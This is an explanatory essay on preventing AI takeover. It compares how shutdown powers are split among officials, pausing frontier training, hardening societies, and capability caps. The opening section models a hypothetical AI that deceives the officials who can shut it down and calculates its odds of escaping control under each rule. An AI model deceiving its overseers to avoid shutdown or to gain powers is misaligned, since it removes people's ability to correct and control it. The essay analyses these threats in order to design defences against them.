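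Emergency powers can speed up a response but give an attacker a single person to capture. The danger depends on what the powers allow. Suppose five officials share responsibility for an AI, which has an independent 10% chance of deceiving each of them. If all five must agree to shut it down, it only has to deceive one, and its chance of success is about 41%. If any one of them can shut it down, it has to deceive all five, and its chance falls to one in 100,000. Letting any one official shut it down makes false alarms more common, so this rule suits systems that people can restart easily. Powers whose use would benefit the AI, such as putting it in charge of the police, should instead require all five to agree, so that it would have to deceive every one of them.

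The last side effect is that people may take more risks when they feel protected. Bernardi and colleagues present this partly as a benefit, since a society that has adapted well can allow wider and more open use of AI. That may be worthwhile when the main risk is misuse by small groups. But when the risk is a takeover, a company that treated each improvement in the world's defences as permission to train a stronger model would use up the safety margin as fast as others created it. It might easily use up more than they created, because nobody can measure the takeover level well.

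### Raising the level or slowing the frontier

Instead of strengthening the world, developers can hold back the AI. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger safeguards before training began and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was moving dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and had fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Smaller research projects continued.

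If the frontier gains 15 points a year, as in the earlier examples, a six-week pause would leave it 1.7 points lower than it would otherwise be. Anthropic's delay would have a smaller effect, because Anthropic continued its research and its competitors did not have to stop. But six weeks is long enough to fix many software flaws. By Anthropic's figures, a serious flaw in open-source software takes an average of two weeks to fix, so a maintainer could fix three in a row.

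The great advantage of slowing frontier AI development over hardening is that it keeps AIs less capable at every route to takeover, including those nobody has thought of, while people can harden only what they know to be at risk. But a country can harden itself without other countries' agreement. Clean air in its buildings and manual switches in its substations make it safer from every AI, including one built by a rival that ignored a treaty. They also help protect it against hackers and ordinary epidemics, which makes the spending easier to justify to voters who don't expect a takeover.

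Bernardi and colleagues write that restrictions on developers get harder to maintain as training becomes cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs keep falling, restrictions delay the point at which many groups can build a given AI but don't prevent it, so their value depends on what people do with the extra time.

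How much time institutions need is disputed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He wants federal law to require companies to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally. This would help address the danger a new model can pose before outsiders know it exists. But he considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

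In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that this falls far short and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he believes the slowdown would probably need an international agreement, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to help bring one about. His main reason is that he doubts researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence. The slow pace of hardening also gives his view some support, since replacing the equipment in a country's power stations could easily take a decade, even if software companies can repair a browser in weeks.

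Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would prevent a takeover only if it stayed below the takeover level. If governments later put AI in command of their armed forces, the takeover level could fall below the limit, and an AI within the limit could then be capable of takeover. Whoever sets the limit would therefore have to monitor what people connect AI to as closely as they monitor its capabilities.
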